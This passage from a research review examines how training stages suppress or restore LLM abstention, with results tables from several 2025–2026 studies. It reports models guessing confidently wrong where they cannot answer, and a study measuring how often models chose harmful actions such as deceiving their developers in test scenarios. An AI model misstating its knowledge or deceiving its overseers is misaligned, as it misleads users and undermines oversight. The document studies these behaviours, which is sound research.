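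The reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued reasoning afterward. When Tsvilodub and colleagues used reinforcement learning to penalize reasoning beyond that point, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

### Whether the ability is lost or only unused

If a model can still detect missing information, later training may have changed how it responds without removing that ability. Restoring abstention should then take very little training. Li and Gu (2026) tested this in *AbstentionOPSD* with a single example, a problem about the cost of a payphone call that omits the initial rate per minute.

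Their method uses two copies of the same Qwen3 reasoning model. One copy stays fixed and gets a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The other gets only the question. At each of ten training steps, the second copy writes 32 responses to the payphone problem, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the instructed copy. The loss is

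(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum over tokens of KL(model without instruction ‖ model with instruction).

The method uses no right answers and no label marking the problem as unanswerable. The table gives results on 744 other questions from math, history and science. The third row is for the same method after one pass through 1,120 questions, some answerable and some not.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: unanswerable declined | Qwen3-4B: answerable solved | Qwen3-8B: unanswerable declined | Qwen3-8B: answerable solved |
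|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% | 47.8% | 92.1% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 78.7% | 90.0% |
| Training on 1,120 questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| Training on one question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 85.9% | 89.1% |

One arithmetic problem can't teach a model to find gaps in history and science questions, so the model must already have had that ability. The choice of problem still mattered. When the researchers restored the missing rate, making the problem answerable, and trained Qwen3-4B on that version, it declined only 45.8% of unanswerable questions, slightly fewer than before. The method was also weaker on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. It raised the share of unanswerable questions declined from 53.5% to 64.1%, a smaller increase than the instruction alone produced. Some of the gain may come from shorter reasoning, because an attempt counted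 as a success only if the model finished reasoning by itself.

Unknown facts are harder to handle because the wording of a question about an obscure person's birthday doesn't reveal whether the model has learned the date, whereas the wording of the payphone problem shows that information is missing. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that fine-tuning on HotpotQA made a model much less likely to admit ignorance. Classifiers could still use the fine-tuned model's internal states to separate known from unknown questions, so the signal had survived the change in behaviour. About 60 training updates on honest responses largely restored the model's tendency to admit ignorance.

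These results weaken one argument for early training. If a short repair restores abstention after other training has suppressed it, developers have less need to make the effects of early training last. But the repair has to come after the training that suppressed abstention, or at least alongside it.

### What reinforcement learning can't start by itself

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model sometimes samples. If a model abstains on a question with probability a, the chance that a group of G sampled responses contains at least one abstention is

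1 − (1 − a)^G.

If each response has a probability a of being an abstention, a group of eight has a 39% chance of containing at least one when a is 6%, and a 0.08% chance when a is 0.01%. In a group without an abstention, the reward for abstaining has no effect, however large it is. Over 19,200 questions, about 15 groups would contain an abstention if a were 0.01%, but probably none would if a were one in a million.

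Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *KARL* when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. A right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention early in training, while the three-way reward from *TruthRL* could push the model towards abstaining on every question.

Their alternative adjusts the reward to the model's current knowledge. For each question, the model samples a group of responses. If at least one is right, right answers receive +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions receive −1. If none is right, abstentions receive +1 and wrong answers receive −1. In a group of eight, a single abstention among seven wrong answers is therefore strongly reinforced, but if all eight answers are wrong, they all receive −1 and the model learns nothing from the group.

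Gao and colleagues apply this reward in two stages. In the first, some questions use the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so that the model improves its answers before it becomes too cautious, and the rest use the adjusted reward. In the second, all questions use the adjusted reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. The table shows how the share of first-stage questions with the ordinary reward affected the final model's results on Natural Questions.

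| First stage | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 0% ordinary reward | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

With only the ordinary reward in the first stage, abstention disappeared. The second stage then gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on any question the model couldn't answer, but the model never sampled an abstention and so never received that reward. Keeping a quarter of the questions on the adjusted reward was enough to prevent this. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% mixture, although the 75% mixture is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

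This is the clearest case of later training failing because earlier training had removed what it needed, but it is a narrow one. The original model abstained on only 6% of questions, and both stages used reinforcement learning. Methods that supply the missing response, such as supervised examples, don't need the model to sample it first.

Early training could still help by leaving more abstentions for later reinforcement learning to reward. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, and training uses a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty of weight 0.05. The best policy then multiplies the model's initial odds of answering by exp(0.3 ÷ 0.05), or about 400. A model that initially abstained 50% of the time would end at about 0.25%, and one that started at 6% would end at about 0.016%. Both would rarely abstain, but if later training used a better reward and sampled responses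 in groups of eight, about 2% of the first model's groups would contain an abstention, compared with only 0.13% of the second's. With no KL penalty, even these rare abstentions could disappear.

The 1.5-billion-parameter math model in the hallucination tax experiments may have sampled refusals only just often enough to learn from them. It barely learned to refuse when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but at 30% its refusal rate rose to about 90%. More unanswerable problems gave it more chances to sample a refusal and be rewarded for it.

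### Supervised examples before reinforcement learning

Developers can make a rare response common enough to sample by first showing the model examples of it. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Abstain-R1*. They wanted the model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing.

The first stage was SFT on 4,600 examples with reasoning and responses written by DeepSeek-V3. The second was reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" scored 0.3, and correctly explaining why it couldn't be answered added 0.7. On an answerable problem, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. The model could also get a point for using the required format.

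| Training | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with correct explanation | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| SFT only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 53.3% | 12.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

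Liang and colleagues conclude that both abstention and explanation are much harder to learn without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Their figures support this for explanation but hardly for abstention. With reinforcement learning alone, the model went from declining 9.4% of unanswerable questions to declining 65.1%, almost as many as with SFT first. The original model already declined often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior. It gave a correct explanation only 0.6% of the time, and SFT made a large difference to explanation.

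The original model also declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals did not initially indicate which questions it could answer. Reinforcement learning reversed that pattern without any supervised examples. The original model seems to have already had much of the necessary ability. Putting five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised its rate of declining unanswerable questions to 59.2% and its rate of correct explanations to 44.4%.

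The last row of the table shows the hallucination tax again. When training included no unanswerable questions, the model declined fewer of them than it had before any training. But its accuracy on answerable questions was ten percentage points higher than with the full method, which gives developers who are judged on accuracy a reason to leave unanswerable questions out.

Here, a few thousand supervised examples made abstention and explanation common enough to sample. Pretraining could also do this, but supervised examples take far less compute, and developers can add them right before the stage that needs them.

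### Timing experiments on other behaviour

The closest controlled experiments on timing study behaviour other than expressing uncertainty or abstaining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the descriptions of AI in their training text. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when facing high-stakes decisions. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving their developers.

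On scenarios that the added documents covered, the base model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with the added documents. The effect of pretraining persisted after both models went through identical SFT and DPO. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first model then chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the second 9%.

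The documents didn't have to be added early to have this effect, though. When they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The effects of early training also didn't always last. A model given extra documents about badly behaved AI behaved worse than the ordinary model before post-training, but better after it.

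Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of that training. Until then, the models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten with warnings, examples of refusing harmful requests and, in some versions, a special token that marked harmful text. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning and then fine-tuning on school math.

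The best starting point depended on how the researchers used the model. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest base and instruction-tuned models, and starting at 20% held up best after the math fine-tuning. With a search procedure that discards a draft if the model gives a high probability to the harmful-text token coming next, starting at 0% was best. Classifiers also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the models with the earliest start.

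An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues note that more data didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

Some of this probably carries over to abstention. Tendencies from pretraining can survive SFT and DPO, and a late start can capture most of the benefit. The harmful-text token also resembles the [IDK] token, since a system can read either token's probability without waiting for the model to write it. An early start might therefore help a token that serves as an internal warning more than it helps abstention in ordinary conversation, but nobody has tested this.

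Three differences limit the comparison:

- Neither experiment included reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the stage most clearly linked to lost abstention.
- Post-training in these experiments did little to oppose the early lesson. Safety examples made up less than a tenth of the SFT and DPO data used by Tice and colleagues, and most of those examples concerned misuse and toxic text. A right-or-wrong reward, by contrast, directly discourages abstention.
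- Early safety labels stay correct throughout training, whereas early labels for ignorance can go stale.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to introduce the same uncertainty objective at different stages and then apply identical alignment. Each existing comparison leaves out a necessary part. The [IDK] experiments used one objective only during continued pretraining and tested the models without aligning them afterwards. Training began early for the knowledgeless models, but they lost most of their factual recall, so they can't show when to teach abstention to a model that keeps its knowledge. *PretrainRL* applied one procedure to base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, but the procedure taught facts, and the base version wasn't aligned afterwards.

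The published Tülu 3 checkpoints show how each training stage changes a model's existing tendency to abstain, but they include no comparison between copies with and without early abstention training. KARL and Abstain-R1 vary the order or content of training, but only within post-training, on models that had already been aligned.

A proper test would split one pretraining run into four copies of the model. One would receive the uncertainty objective midway through pretraining, another at the end and a third during SFT, for the same number of tokens each. The fourth would never receive it. All four would otherwise see the same text and then go through the same preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Researchers would need to run the reinforcement learning twice, once with a right-or-wrong reward and once with a reward for appropriate abstention. The first run would show whether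 early uncertainty training survives later training that works against it, and the second whether it still helps when later training teaches the same thing.

They would also have to compare the copies at equal coverage and on questions that all of them had learned to answer.

Few such tests are likely, largely because of the compute they require. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, and the researchers didn't have the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Reinforcement learning takes much less compute. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 hours on A100 processors for each 7- or 8-billion-parameter model. Researchers could therefore compare the end of pretraining with SFT using fairly little compute if they started from a public checkpoint. Testing an early start would take far more, because every copy would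 have to complete the rest of pretraining.
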